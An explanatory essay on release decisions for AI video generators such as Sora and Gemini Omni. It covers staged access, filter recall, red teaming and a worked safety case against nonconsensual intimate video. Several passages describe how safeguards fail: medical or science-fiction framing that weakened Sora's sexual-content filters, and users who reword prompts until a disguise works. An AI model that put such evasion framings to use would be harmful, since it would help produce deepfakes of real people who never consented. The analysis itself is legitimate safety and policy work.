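# How AI companies decide to release video generators, and whether a safety case comes first

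## What a video generator release is and what a safety case is

A video generator is an AI model that produces video, often with sound, from a written description, a still image or existing footage. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, largely decide for themselves who can use a new one first, which features to leave off at launch, and how much safety evidence to publish beforehand. Some researchers want that evidence presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation.

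### What the models do

OpenAI opened its first Sora to the public in December 2024. It began each clip as something like television static and removed the noise over many steps until a scene appeared. Clips could last up to 20 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Sora 2 added synchronised dialogue and sound effects a year later. By November 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was making clips of 3 to 15 seconds with several speaking characters, each separately controllable. Developers pay $0.07 per second of 720p video, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), so a 15-second clip costs about a dollar.

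Current models also edit existing footage. A user uploads a real video and types the change they want, such as another background, an extra object or a different action. In its May 2026 launch post, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google invited people to ask the model to change what happens in a video they had shot. Version 1.1 could also extend a clip past its end, drawing on up to ten seconds of what came before, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*.

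Editing probably matters more for safety than video length or picture quality. An uploaded clip gives the model a person's actual face, clothes and living room, which a written prompt can only describe, and the model can keep all of them while changing what the person does.

### The harms, and who bears them

Six kinds of harm recur in the argument over release. The first is non-consensual intimate imagery, which is sexual or nude video of a real person, including AI-made video, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The second is child sexual abuse material, which is the gravest and which companies filter most strictly. The third is impersonation for fraud, such as a video in which someone the viewer recognises appears to ask for money. The fourth is false news footage, which shows events that never happened. The fifth is the use of a person's likeness, meaning their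 recognisable face, body or voice, without permission, even if nothing in the video is sexual or fraudulent. The sixth is the copying of protected characters and films.

In most of these cases, the person harmed is not a user. After Sora 2 came out, people made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, and the daughters of both men publicly asked people to stop, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Japan's Content Overseas Distribution Association, which represents rights holders, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work and alleged that some of the output closely resembled it, according to PocketGamer.biz's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch*.

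This matters because many of a company's safety measures apply to its users, who accept the terms, pass the age check, and lose their accounts if they break the rules. A woman whose former partner uploads her photograph has agreed to nothing and may not know that the product exists. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI came to allow videos made from photos of family and friends if the uploader attested that those people had consented. The procedure did not involve the people in the photos. Google's avatar feature, by contrast, requires people to record themselves speaking a series of numbers before it will build a digital double of them, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*.

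Users get hurt too. Researchers at the campaign group Ekō opened teenage accounts on Sora 2 and reported that they could generate videos of school shootings and self-harm with a few clicks, and that the feed recommended antisemitic clips to child users.

Some of these harms are visible in the clip, and others depend on how people use it. A filter can detect nudity, but it can't detect how someone will later caption a video of an invented street protest. OpenAI gave such a protest as an example of a scene with both legitimate and deceptive uses, and added that preventing every such problem was neither practical nor advisable.

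### The ladder of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to generative AI, from fully closed to fully open, and groups paid and free access together. Separating them is useful for video generators because companies often open a new model to subscribers first.

| Step | Who can use the model | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Yes |
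| Chosen testers | People the company picks, such as artists or safety testers | Yes |
| Invitation | People who receive an invitation | Yes |
| Paid tier | Anyone with a payment card | Access yes, finished videos no |
| Free tier | Anyone who signs up | Access yes, finished videos no |
| API (access for other companies' software) | Other companies, and through them their customers | Access yes, at a cost to products that depend on it; finished videos no |
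| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | No |

Staged release means moving up this ladder one step at a time, with a chance to stop or change course between steps. Companies do not always follow the order. Google began rolling out Gemini Omni to paying subscribers and to YouTube Shorts users, for free, in the same week, and promised the API for later. Companies can also release a model but hold back a feature. Gemini Omni can change what a person in a video says, but Google DeepMind said in its May 2026 model card, *Gemini Omni Flash*, that it was restricting this ability for the time being.

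Every step short of open weights leaves the model on computers that its maker, or a partner, controls. This arrangement is called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to an earlier writer, Shevlane. People reach the model through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission. The developer can also withdraw the model from everyone. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that the Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, and the company set the API's end for 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed a report that by October OpenAI was in talks to give a single film-making startup access to Sora, which would be a move from public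 access back to one chosen partner. Withdrawing access does not remove videos that people have already downloaded and passed on. Even at the lower steps, a tester can save a clip or share a password.

API access reduces the developer's control in a less obvious way, because another firm may set the filters that customers encounter. The music company Suno sells a video tool that runs on its own adaptation of H3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Suno's filters block attempts to recreate particular artists, public figures or copyrighted works, and the company warns that prompts that work on other platforms may fail on its own, according to Mediasat's *AI Music Service Suno Launches Music Video Generation* (2026). The same underlying model can therefore have strict rules in one product and lax rules in another.

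In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify them. This cannot be undone. The developer may still withhold other things, such as the training data, which is why *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates downloadable models from fully open ones. Solaiman observed that people who hold the files can more easily weaken or disable content filters, and that restricting downloads to approved people is unreliable because they share the files with others. Weights can also become public by accident. In 2022 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

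Publishing a model doesn't make it usable by everyone, since large models need expensive hardware. But *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a simple interface can put either an open or a closed model within reach of malicious people with few technical skills. A model's release level determines who is allowed to use it, but price, hardware and ease of use also affect how many people can.

Launch announcements tend to obscure that a paid tier is already public access. Anyone can sign up, whereas the company chooses its testers. Adobe's Firefly plan costs $9.99 a month, and the same product also offers video models from Google, Kling, Runway and Luma AI, according to Creative Bloq's *So, what are the best AI video generators*. Some people get a paid tier free; Google, for example, has offered students a year of Omni at no charge. Opening a model to subscribers first may slow user growth and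 deter some abusers, but the company no longer chooses who gets access.

### Tests and safeguards

Before release, and often after it, companies commission red teaming, in which testers try to make the system produce content it should not. This can reveal weaknesses that a list of banned words would miss. Red teamers testing the first Sora found that medical or science-fiction settings weakened its protection against sexual content, and OpenAI then built further defences.

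Those defences, called safeguards, are the filters, monitors, account rules and human review around a model. Some act on the request before the model makes anything. Others inspect the finished video and withhold it if it breaks the rules. Sora's child-safety classifiers, for instance, examined two frames from each second of video.

A filter's performance can be measured by its recall, the share of unsafe outputs it blocks, and its false-block rate, the share of harmless outputs it wrongly blocks. Making a filter stricter tends to raise both, and a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall but would also block every harmless output. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports 98.40% recall for sexual content that uses a person's likeness. It also reports that 97.60% of harmless material in that category passed, which makes the false-block rate 2.40%.

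If people made 100,000 real attempts to generate unsafe videos and the filter performed just as well, 1,600 videos would get through. It might perform worse, because OpenAI measured recall on adversarial prompts gathered through its red teaming, and the public may think of others. Recall also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. For a later image model, OpenAI calculated recall only over images that an automated grader had judged to break its policy, so harmful images that the grader missed would not be counted.

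Provenance signals are watermarks and signed metadata that show that a file was made with AI and which product made it. Examples are SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, and C2PA, an industry standard for metadata. These signals do not stop anyone from making a video. They help a newsroom check a suspicious clip, but they do much less for someone depicted in a fake sexual video, because the harm hardly depends on viewers believing that the footage is real.

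### A report of what was done, and an argument that it is enough

OpenAI describes a model's design, tests, limits and safeguards in a system card, and Google does so in a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes model cards as "simple, structured overviews". OpenAI dated the Sora 2 system card 30 September 2025, the day it released the model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition from safety engineering, in which a safety case must argue in a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" way that people can safely use the system for one particular purpose and in one particular setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), it has to explain why the information it presents gives enough assurance, so it is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information" or a checklist of good practices that the developer followed.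 The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue that it is safe. Typically, the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-makers then read it.

A system card can report the 98.40% figure, add, as OpenAI did, that some violations may still get past the safeguards, and be complete. A safety case would also need estimates of how many people will attempt violations and how many victims the remaining 1.6% implies, along with an argument that this number is tolerable. It would need to specify the setting too, because an argument that holds for a few hundred invited artists does not carry over to anyone who can pay. Each new stage of release would therefore need a new argument.

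Safety cases are an awkward fit for video generators. Buhl and colleagues wrote about catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, though they allow that safety cases could address other risks. Video generators mostly harm people one at a time. Engineering alone cannot determine how many fake sexual videos a year would count as "safe enough", and a developer might reasonably hesitate to put any number in writing.

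People hold four competing views on how companies should make these decisions. Supporters of staged release hold that a company learns what goes wrong mainly from real use, so it should widen access gradually, monitor closely and adjust, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Supporters of a safety case first hold that the developer bears the burden of proof, and that outsiders should get access only after someone has made the safety case and someone else has checked it. Critics of commercial pressure, such as Ekō, which called Sora 2 "a system built for engagement and profit, not safety", doubt that a company competing for users and revenue will judge its own evidence honestly under either procedure. Sceptics of access limits think that restricting one product achieves little while people can download comparable models or subscribe to them cheaply, and that such limits leave a few large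 companies deciding who may use the technology.

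## The case for releasing in stages and learning from use

OpenAI has made the case for staged release several times since 2019. The shortest version is in *Sora*, the page that previewed the company's first video generator in February 2024. OpenAI argues there that no amount of testing can predict every way people will abuse a model, so it has to learn from real use.

### The argument

Testers are few, and they mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of. A red teamer with a list of banned subjects will try nudity, gore and terrorism, while the public will have motives that the list doesn't cover. If some misuse appears only after ordinary people have the model, the company is better off discovering it among 300 users than among three million, because it can watch a small group closely and fix what it finds before letting more people in.

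The best evidence for this comes from text generators. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed two years of giving developers access to models such as GPT-3. OpenAI had worried about political disinformation, and it had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence campaigns relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot with longer outputs then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations. Meanwhile, users were advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, which had barely featured in the company's risk assessments. OpenAI's prediction was sensible, but it led to a safeguard against the wrong thing. The company also found that standard academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing.

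Real use can also reveal failures that are too rare to show up reliably in a trial. In the first Sora's trial with artists, more than 300 people made over 500,000 requests in nine months, according to OpenAI. If one request in a million triggers a serious failure, a trial of 500,000 requests has only about a 39% chance of including one, and it would take about three million requests to raise that chance to 95%. OpenAI also chose the artists, who presumably had little wish to abuse the model.

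OpenAI also argued in *Sora is here* (2024), which announced the December launch, that releasing the technology then would give society time to explore it and develop norms and safeguards. This argument favors releasing early, while the argument from unforeseen misuse favors releasing to few people at first. The two can conflict, because a trial with 300 artists does not accustom the public to fake video.

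OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* combines both arguments in its case for iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This reasoning assumes that AI improves gradually enough for a company to apply what it learns from one model to the next. That assumption held less well when Sora 2 added speech, because use of the first Sora had not shown how people would abuse dialogue. The document still allows for OpenAI to limit some models to trusted users or keep them in controlled settings.

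### From GPT-2 to the DALL·E 2 waitlist

OpenAI first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious use and publish a much smaller version instead. That version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, nine months after the announcement.

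Between these steps, outside researchers studied the models. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. A Middlebury Institute team tested GPT-2 with four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

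OpenAI and one of its former staff now disagree about how to interpret the GPT-2 release. The company's statement on safety and alignment presents it as a product of older thinking, when OpenAI treated systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had worked on the release and later co-wrote the 2022 review, rejected that account, arguing that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, exactly as its current philosophy recommends. OpenAI's account implies that it should release later models faster than GPT-2, while Brundage's implies that the original example of iterative deployment took nine months.

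With DALL·E 2, an image generator, OpenAI controlled the number of users instead of the size of the model. DALL·E 2 ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could let people in gradually and watch what they made. In the spring of 2022 it admitted 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then added 1,000 people a week, and in July it began inviting a million people from the waitlist. According to *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI changed the system after the research preview by making its filters more accurate and rejecting uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

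The waitlist ended in September, when 1.5 million people were already making more than two million images a day. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI credited safeguards it had improved by learning from use. Creative Bloq noted that OpenAI had also just lifted a ban on editing real human faces, and that Stable Diffusion, an open-source rival, was drawing criticism because people used it to make violent and pornographic images. OpenAI's explanation may be correct, but the arrival of a less restricted competitor could have prompted the same decision.

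### How Sora and Gemini Omni reached the public

The same pattern recurs with video generators, usually with shorter gaps between steps.

| Release | First users | Held back | Later widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora preview, 15 February 2024 | Red teamers; chosen artists, designers and film-makers | All public access | Launch to subscribers, December 2024 |
| Sora, 9 December 2024 | Adult ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | Uploads of people, except for a small pilot group | Subscribers in the UK and Europe, 28 February 2025 |
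| Sora 2, 30 September 2025 | Invited users in the US and Canada | Video-to-video; public figures; other real people unless they gave consent through the app | API by 7 October; sign-up without invitation in four countries by the end of October; then an Android app |
| Gemini Omni Flash, 19 May 2026 | Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers; free users of YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create from the same week | Editing of speech and other audio; clips over 10 seconds | API preview, 30 June 2026 |
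| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 5 November 2026 | Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app; free users in Flow and Vids; developers through the API | Gemini app access for Plus and Pro subscribers | Runway's paid plans, 10 November 2026 |

OpenAI widened access to Sora 2 faster than to any of its other models. It wrote on launch day that an API would follow, and by 7 October Flora had used the API to build the model into its own product. In *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), Flora told customers that the API rejected real people and uploaded images of human faces. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* reported that people in the US, Canada, Japan and Korea could join without an invitation for a limited time, and that OpenAI had launched the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam. About a week after OpenAI dropped the invitations, Android Authority was able to install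 the Android version and start making videos straight away.

The first Sora spent nearly ten months with chosen testers. Sora 2 went from invitations to open sign-up in about one month, at least in some countries, and Gemini Omni Flash began reaching free users in the same week as subscribers. Companies can reasonably defend this acceleration by saying that they reuse the filters and experience from an earlier model when they release a later one. OpenAI wrote that Sora 2's safeguards built on what it had learned from the first Sora. But this defence is weaker for abilities the earlier model lacked.

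### Stated reasons and likely reasons

Companies restrict a launch for several reasons at once and tend to explain only some of them. When OpenAI launched the first Sora in December 2024, it said it was limiting uploads of people because it feared deepfakes, and that it planned to offer the feature more widely as its defences improved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead linked the delay in Europe to regulation, according to The Peninsula's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025).

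OpenAI gave no safety reason for opening Sora to subscribers only. The closest its launch post came to an explanation was a remark that the company was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone, which suggests that computing cost mattered. OpenAI was also short of capacity and temporarily stopped creating Sora accounts because of heavy traffic, according to *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Revenue is another plausible motive, since Sora gave people one more reason to subscribe, but that is an inference.

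Sora 2 was free to anyone with access, although VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT Pro subscribers received a higher-quality version. OpenAI presented the invitations as part of iterative deployment. The invitations probably also rationed computing power, since OpenAI described its free limits as "subject to compute constraints," as quoted in ETCentric's *OpenAI Sora 2 Vid Generator Has Sound and Social Features*.

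The invitations also helped spread the app. Each person admitted could invite four friends, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real*. If every newcomer had used all four invitations, 1,000 initial users would have grown to more than a million in five rounds. People soon offered codes for resale, as ETCentric noted, although OpenAI's terms forbade it. A scheme like this slows the growth of the user base but gives the company little control over who joins.

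The features missing from Sora 2 are better evidence of caution. Users of the first Sora could upload a video and rework it. At launch, Sora 2 accepted no video uploads and restricted photos of realistic people. People could appear in videos only if they registered their likeness in the app. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could then see every video that included them, even other users' drafts, and could delete any of those videos or withdraw permission. A company has little commercial reason to remove an ability its customers already had, so the reason OpenAI gave, fear of deepfakes, is the most likely explanation.

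Google was similarly explicit about speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote that the company was still testing the feature and working out how to offer it responsibly, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). The explanation is believable because speech editing has an obvious use in impersonating real people. The Next Web described the 10-second cap on clips as a deployment decision rather than a limit of the model. That decision looks more like a matter of cost than of safety, since shorter clips take less computing.

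Paying subscribers don't seem to have been a test group for Gemini Omni Flash. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video* reported that all three paid tiers had access on launch day and that YouTube's free users would start getting it that week, which left Google at most a few days to learn from subscribers first. Developers waited six weeks after launch for the API preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* dates it to 30 June and lists audio input as unsupported.

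The rollout of Omni 1.2 Flash is even harder to explain as caution. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported that only Ultra subscribers could make 15-second videos in the Gemini app, while Google Vids offered videos of that length at no extra cost. Free users could direct scenes and make successive edits in Flow, though it was unclear whether they had every new capability. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have used the free products instead. Selling the top subscription or managing demand in the app would explain the restriction better, but Oberoi reported no reason from Google and no date when Plus and Pro subscribers would get the longer videos.

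Charging first is common well beyond these two companies. Runway sells video tools and offers other developers' models alongside its own. Its *Product Updates & Changelog* has five entries between 18 September and 12 November 2026 that add other companies' video generators or new ways of running them, and four are marked for paid plans. The fifth let every user make quick 480p drafts with ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 through Runway's assistant. Runway also limited a background remover and a sound-effects generator to paid plans, though both pose far less deepfake risk than a video generator, so it evidently decides what to put behind the paywall based more on its business model than on the danger of each tool.

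None of this shows how the companies decided that a stage had served its purpose. Neither of OpenAI's Sora cards gives a threshold for launching the model or widening access, or names the person or committee that made the decision. Google explained why it was holding back speech editing but specified no test the feature had to pass, and The Next Web noted that the company had given no timeline.

OpenAI publishes deployment criteria for some other dangers. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, had four categories when the first Sora launched: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI acknowledged a potential risk from persuasion and pointed to its likeness filters and provenance signals as safeguards. It reported no evidence of significant risk from Sora in the other three categories. Sexual deepfakes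 did not fit naturally into any of the categories, so the company's main published framework had no obvious threshold for one of the gravest harms a video generator can cause.

### What a stage needs in order to teach anything

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which concerns models that work on long tasks, argues that testing before release must go together with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This is a useful standard, and the stages described above vary a great deal in how well they meet it.

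Monitoring was weakest for GPT-2, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. A company that hosts a video generator can see far more of how people use it, but cannot track a clip once someone downloads it. Fraud and false news cause harm in private messages and on other platforms, so the company learns about them only if a victim, a journalist or another company tells it.

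The early users also need to resemble the people who will later misuse the model. OpenAI's account of its trial with artists is more specific about what artists wanted than about misuse. The most specific change it reported was a loosening of the rules. Artists found the visible watermark a nuisance, so the company let paying users download videos without it, while keeping the metadata. The trial also persuaded OpenAI that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects. OpenAI said the trial also helped it see where it needed tighter restrictions, but gave no example. The red teamers, who were trying to break the model, exposed gaps in its filters that OpenAI worked to close before release.

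OpenAI's pilot for uploads of people was closer to an experiment. The company gave a single risky feature to a small group, banned images of minors and promised in-depth monitoring. It did not say how many people were in the pilot, how long it would last or what result would end it. In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI described new controls on likeness but did not report what the pilot had found.

Releasing in stages is also of little use unless bad results can change what the company does next. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to publish the full GPT-2. This was the closest it came to a stopping rule, and it did not say how bad the findings would have to be. By the final release, the Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, and OpenAI's detector was well short of the 99.9% accuracy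 that the company had said a deployed system would probably need.

OpenAI published the full model anyway, partly to give other researchers an example of a complete staged release. The decision may well have been right, since larger language models from other developers were available by then and holding GPT-2 back might have achieved little. But OpenAI had not said in advance what would stop the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence affected the decision or the company was following a timetable. The 2022 review has the same gap, because OpenAI explained that it had ended the API waitlist after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse but gave no measure of that confidence.

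Learning also takes time. Sora 2's API came out a week or less after its launch. That was long enough to notice a surge of videos about one celebrity, but probably too short to collect examples of a new kind of abuse, adjust a filter and check that the change worked. It was also short for a person who had to discover a fake of themselves, complain and wait for an answer.

### Who pays for the lessons

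The obvious objection to learning from use is that other people bear the harm while the company learns. If users discover a way to get sexual deepfakes past a filter, OpenAI or Google may find out only because someone has already made one of a real person. Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, that person hasn't agreed to take a risk, and may gain nothing from the product. OpenAI conceded the general point in 2022, when it wrote that the interests of users and society may diverge because of "negative externalities", meaning harms to people outside the transaction. Its example was automated copywriting, which can help content producers while degrading public information.

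The companies can reasonably reply that they would still block the worst abuses from the start. OpenAI said that it was blocking child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes from the day it launched the first Sora, and it meant the gradual approach mainly for areas where context mattered or the risks were new. If a safeguard fails, a small release should harm fewer people than a large one. If the misuse really was unforeseeable, more months of laboratory testing would not have protected those people either.

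The argument that a staged release harms fewer people holds against a company that would otherwise launch to everyone at once. It is less persuasive to critics who want the company to wait for better evidence, because they are comparing a small number of victims with none. Blocking depends on filters that OpenAI expected to miss some violations. Sora 2's consent controls had a similar limit. People who registered their likeness could review and delete videos made with it, but people who never joined the app depended on the company's filters to keep them out of videos.

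OpenAI also cannot use the argument from unforeseen misuse to excuse harms that it foresaw. It was already rejecting attempts to depict public figures in DALL·E 2 in 2022, and it announced a similar block for Sora 2. People still used Sora 2 to make videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams. Before launch, a tester could have discovered that this was possible by typing in either name.

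## The case for a safety case before anyone outside gets access

Supporters of a safety case would have required OpenAI to type in those two names before giving anyone outside access. They want outsiders to wait until someone has checked the safety case, but they must make an exception for hired testers, who supply much of its evidence.

Under a safety-case rule, a lack of evidence of misuse is a weak reason to release a model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse, but the rule would have required evidence that the model was safe.

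### From nuclear plants to AI models

The safety case began in Britain's nuclear industry with the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, according to *Regulatory reform*, a history by the consultancy Risktec. It spread to other hazardous industries after the accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that they were safe by following design rules, but a company could follow every rule and still overlook a danger that none of them covered. Buhl and colleagues recount that a series of accidents led critics to argue that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

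The most influential British example followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's official inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations in 1992 put the main recommendations into effect (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). The regulator had to accept the safety case before operations began (Baily, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, 1996). Supporters of a safety case for AI most want to copy this power to refuse.

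The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys. For military aircraft, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* sets out a structure of claim, argument and evidence. A claim might be that leaking fuel cannot reach a hot pipe. The argument would be that a barrier separates them, and the evidence would be leak tests and inspection records. If an inspector later finds a crack in the barrier, the safety case shows which claim is no longer supported.

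*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI in six steps. The developer defines the system and where it will operate, specifies the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part, and assesses the risk from parts acting together. Two of the arguments the paper describes suit a video generator. The developer can argue that the model cannot produce the harm even without restrictions (an inability argument), or that it cannot do so with the safeguards in place (a control argument).

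Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues divided a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid). Their example objective was that an AI system should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind stated that it aimed to justify releases with safety cases showing that the risk of misuse was tolerably low.

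*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents the safety case closest to what a video generator would need. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team to get forbidden answers past the safeguards and plots how many requests each tester gets through against the time spent. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much effort, and compares the resulting risk with the risk if it had never released the assistant. If the assistant poses more risk than a set threshold allows, the developer does not launch. After launch, the red team keeps attacking, and the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

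In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both posts are about the company's most capable general-purpose models.

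These writers were mainly concerned with catastrophes. Clymer and Gabrieli accept that people could use the term for other harms, such as bias, and nothing in the method rules out applying it to sexual deepfakes. But safety engineers usually assess a system's intended use under stated operating conditions and set adversarial use aside, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, drawing on his doctoral training at the University of York. The problem with sexual deepfakes is adversarial use, so the 2025 example is a better guide than a safety case for an oil platform.

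Even that example needs changing for video generators. It defines a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice. The novice would probably need many useful answers, so a filter that blocks most requests might stop the project. But a sexual video of a real person takes minutes to make, and one successful request is enough to cause harm.

Testing for intimate imagery is easier than testing for help with biological weapons. A developer cannot safely check whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, so testers use stand-in tasks. With a video generator, they can try to make sexual videos of adults who have agreed to take part and count how often they succeed.

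### A worked case for intimate imagery

Suppose a company has given its video generator to chosen testers and now wants to open it to any adult who pays. Subscribers could upload a photo of a person and turn it into a clip of up to 15 seconds. The test results below come from OpenAI's Sora 2 system card, and the other numbers are illustrative.

The company's top claim is that, with its safeguards in place, this release will produce no more than 100 nonconsensual sexual videos of real people a month. The claim covers only adult subscribers using the company's own website, not a free tier, an API or open weights. If the company published the weights, the argument could rely only on what the model itself was unable to make.

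The limit of 100 is arbitrary, as any first proposal would be. This safety case counts every abusive video the generator makes. The company might prefer to count only the harm its product adds to what people could already do with other tools, as the 2025 example does. A generator that made thousands of abusive videos could then count as nearly harmless if rival products made them just as easily, and a woman in one of those videos would have little reason to accept that.

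Five sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the model is bad at making sexual video even with the filters off | An audit of the data; tests of the unfiltered model | It may learn enough about bodies from art, beachwear and medical footage |
| Input filter: it blocks most abusive requests and uploads | Attacks in several languages, using photos of consenting adults | Harmless wording can disguise an abusive request |
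| Output filter: it blocks nearly all sexual videos that get past the input filter | Recall on videos that the filter's engineers have never seen | Both filters may miss the same things |
| Account enforcement: people who keep trying soon lose access | A separate test of how easily banned users can return | Shared accounts and borrowed payment cards |
| Response time: the company closes a new gap before many people use it | Timed drills, including outside working hours | Victims may not know that a video exists |

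The first sub-claim probably provides little support. OpenAI filtered Sora 2's training data and still warned that the model might produce sexual content without further safeguards. The company in this example therefore has to rely mainly on a control argument.

#### What the filters let through

If people make a billion videos a month and one in 1,000 is an attempt at a sexual video of a real person, there are a million attempts. Sora 2's recall for sexual content using a likeness was 98.40%. At that rate, 16,000 videos would get through each month, which is 160 times the limit in the claim.

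This may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI measured recall only at output. It ran its test prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse them, then checked how much of the unsafe material its safeguards blocked. An input filter might have stopped many of those requests first, but the card gives no recall for that filter. To get from 16,000 videos down to 100, the other safeguards would have to stop 99.4% of what the output filter misses. If the same disguise, such as a medical setting, got past both filters, multiplying their miss rates would make this target look easier to reach than it is.

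Showing that the safeguards work this well would also take a large test. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one attempt in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 representative attempts without a miss. OpenAI used thousands of prompts across all the categories it tested. Even if the safeguards caught all of 3,000 attempts, testers could conclude only that the miss rate is below about one in 1,000, which in this example could still mean 1,000 videos a month.

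Persistent users are another problem. If each try were independent, a user facing a filter with 98.40% recall would succeed within 10 tries about 15% of the time and within 50 tries about 55% of the time. Real tries are not independent, so these odds are too high for a user who repeats the same request, which the filter will often refuse again, and too low for one who rewords it each time and learns what the filter reacts to. A disguise that works once will probably keep working, for that user and for anyone they tell.

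This affects how many people are harmed. Imagine 50,000 users who make 20 attempts each, again a million in total. If every attempt were independent, about 13,800 users would get at least one video. If instead 1.6% of users knew a trick that always worked and everyone else always failed, 800 users would get 20 videos each. Recall is 98.40% and 16,000 videos get through in both cases, but if each user targets one person, the independent case produces about 17 times as many victims. Clymer and colleagues report results separately for each tester in their 2025 example, and doing the same here would help show which case is closer to the truth.

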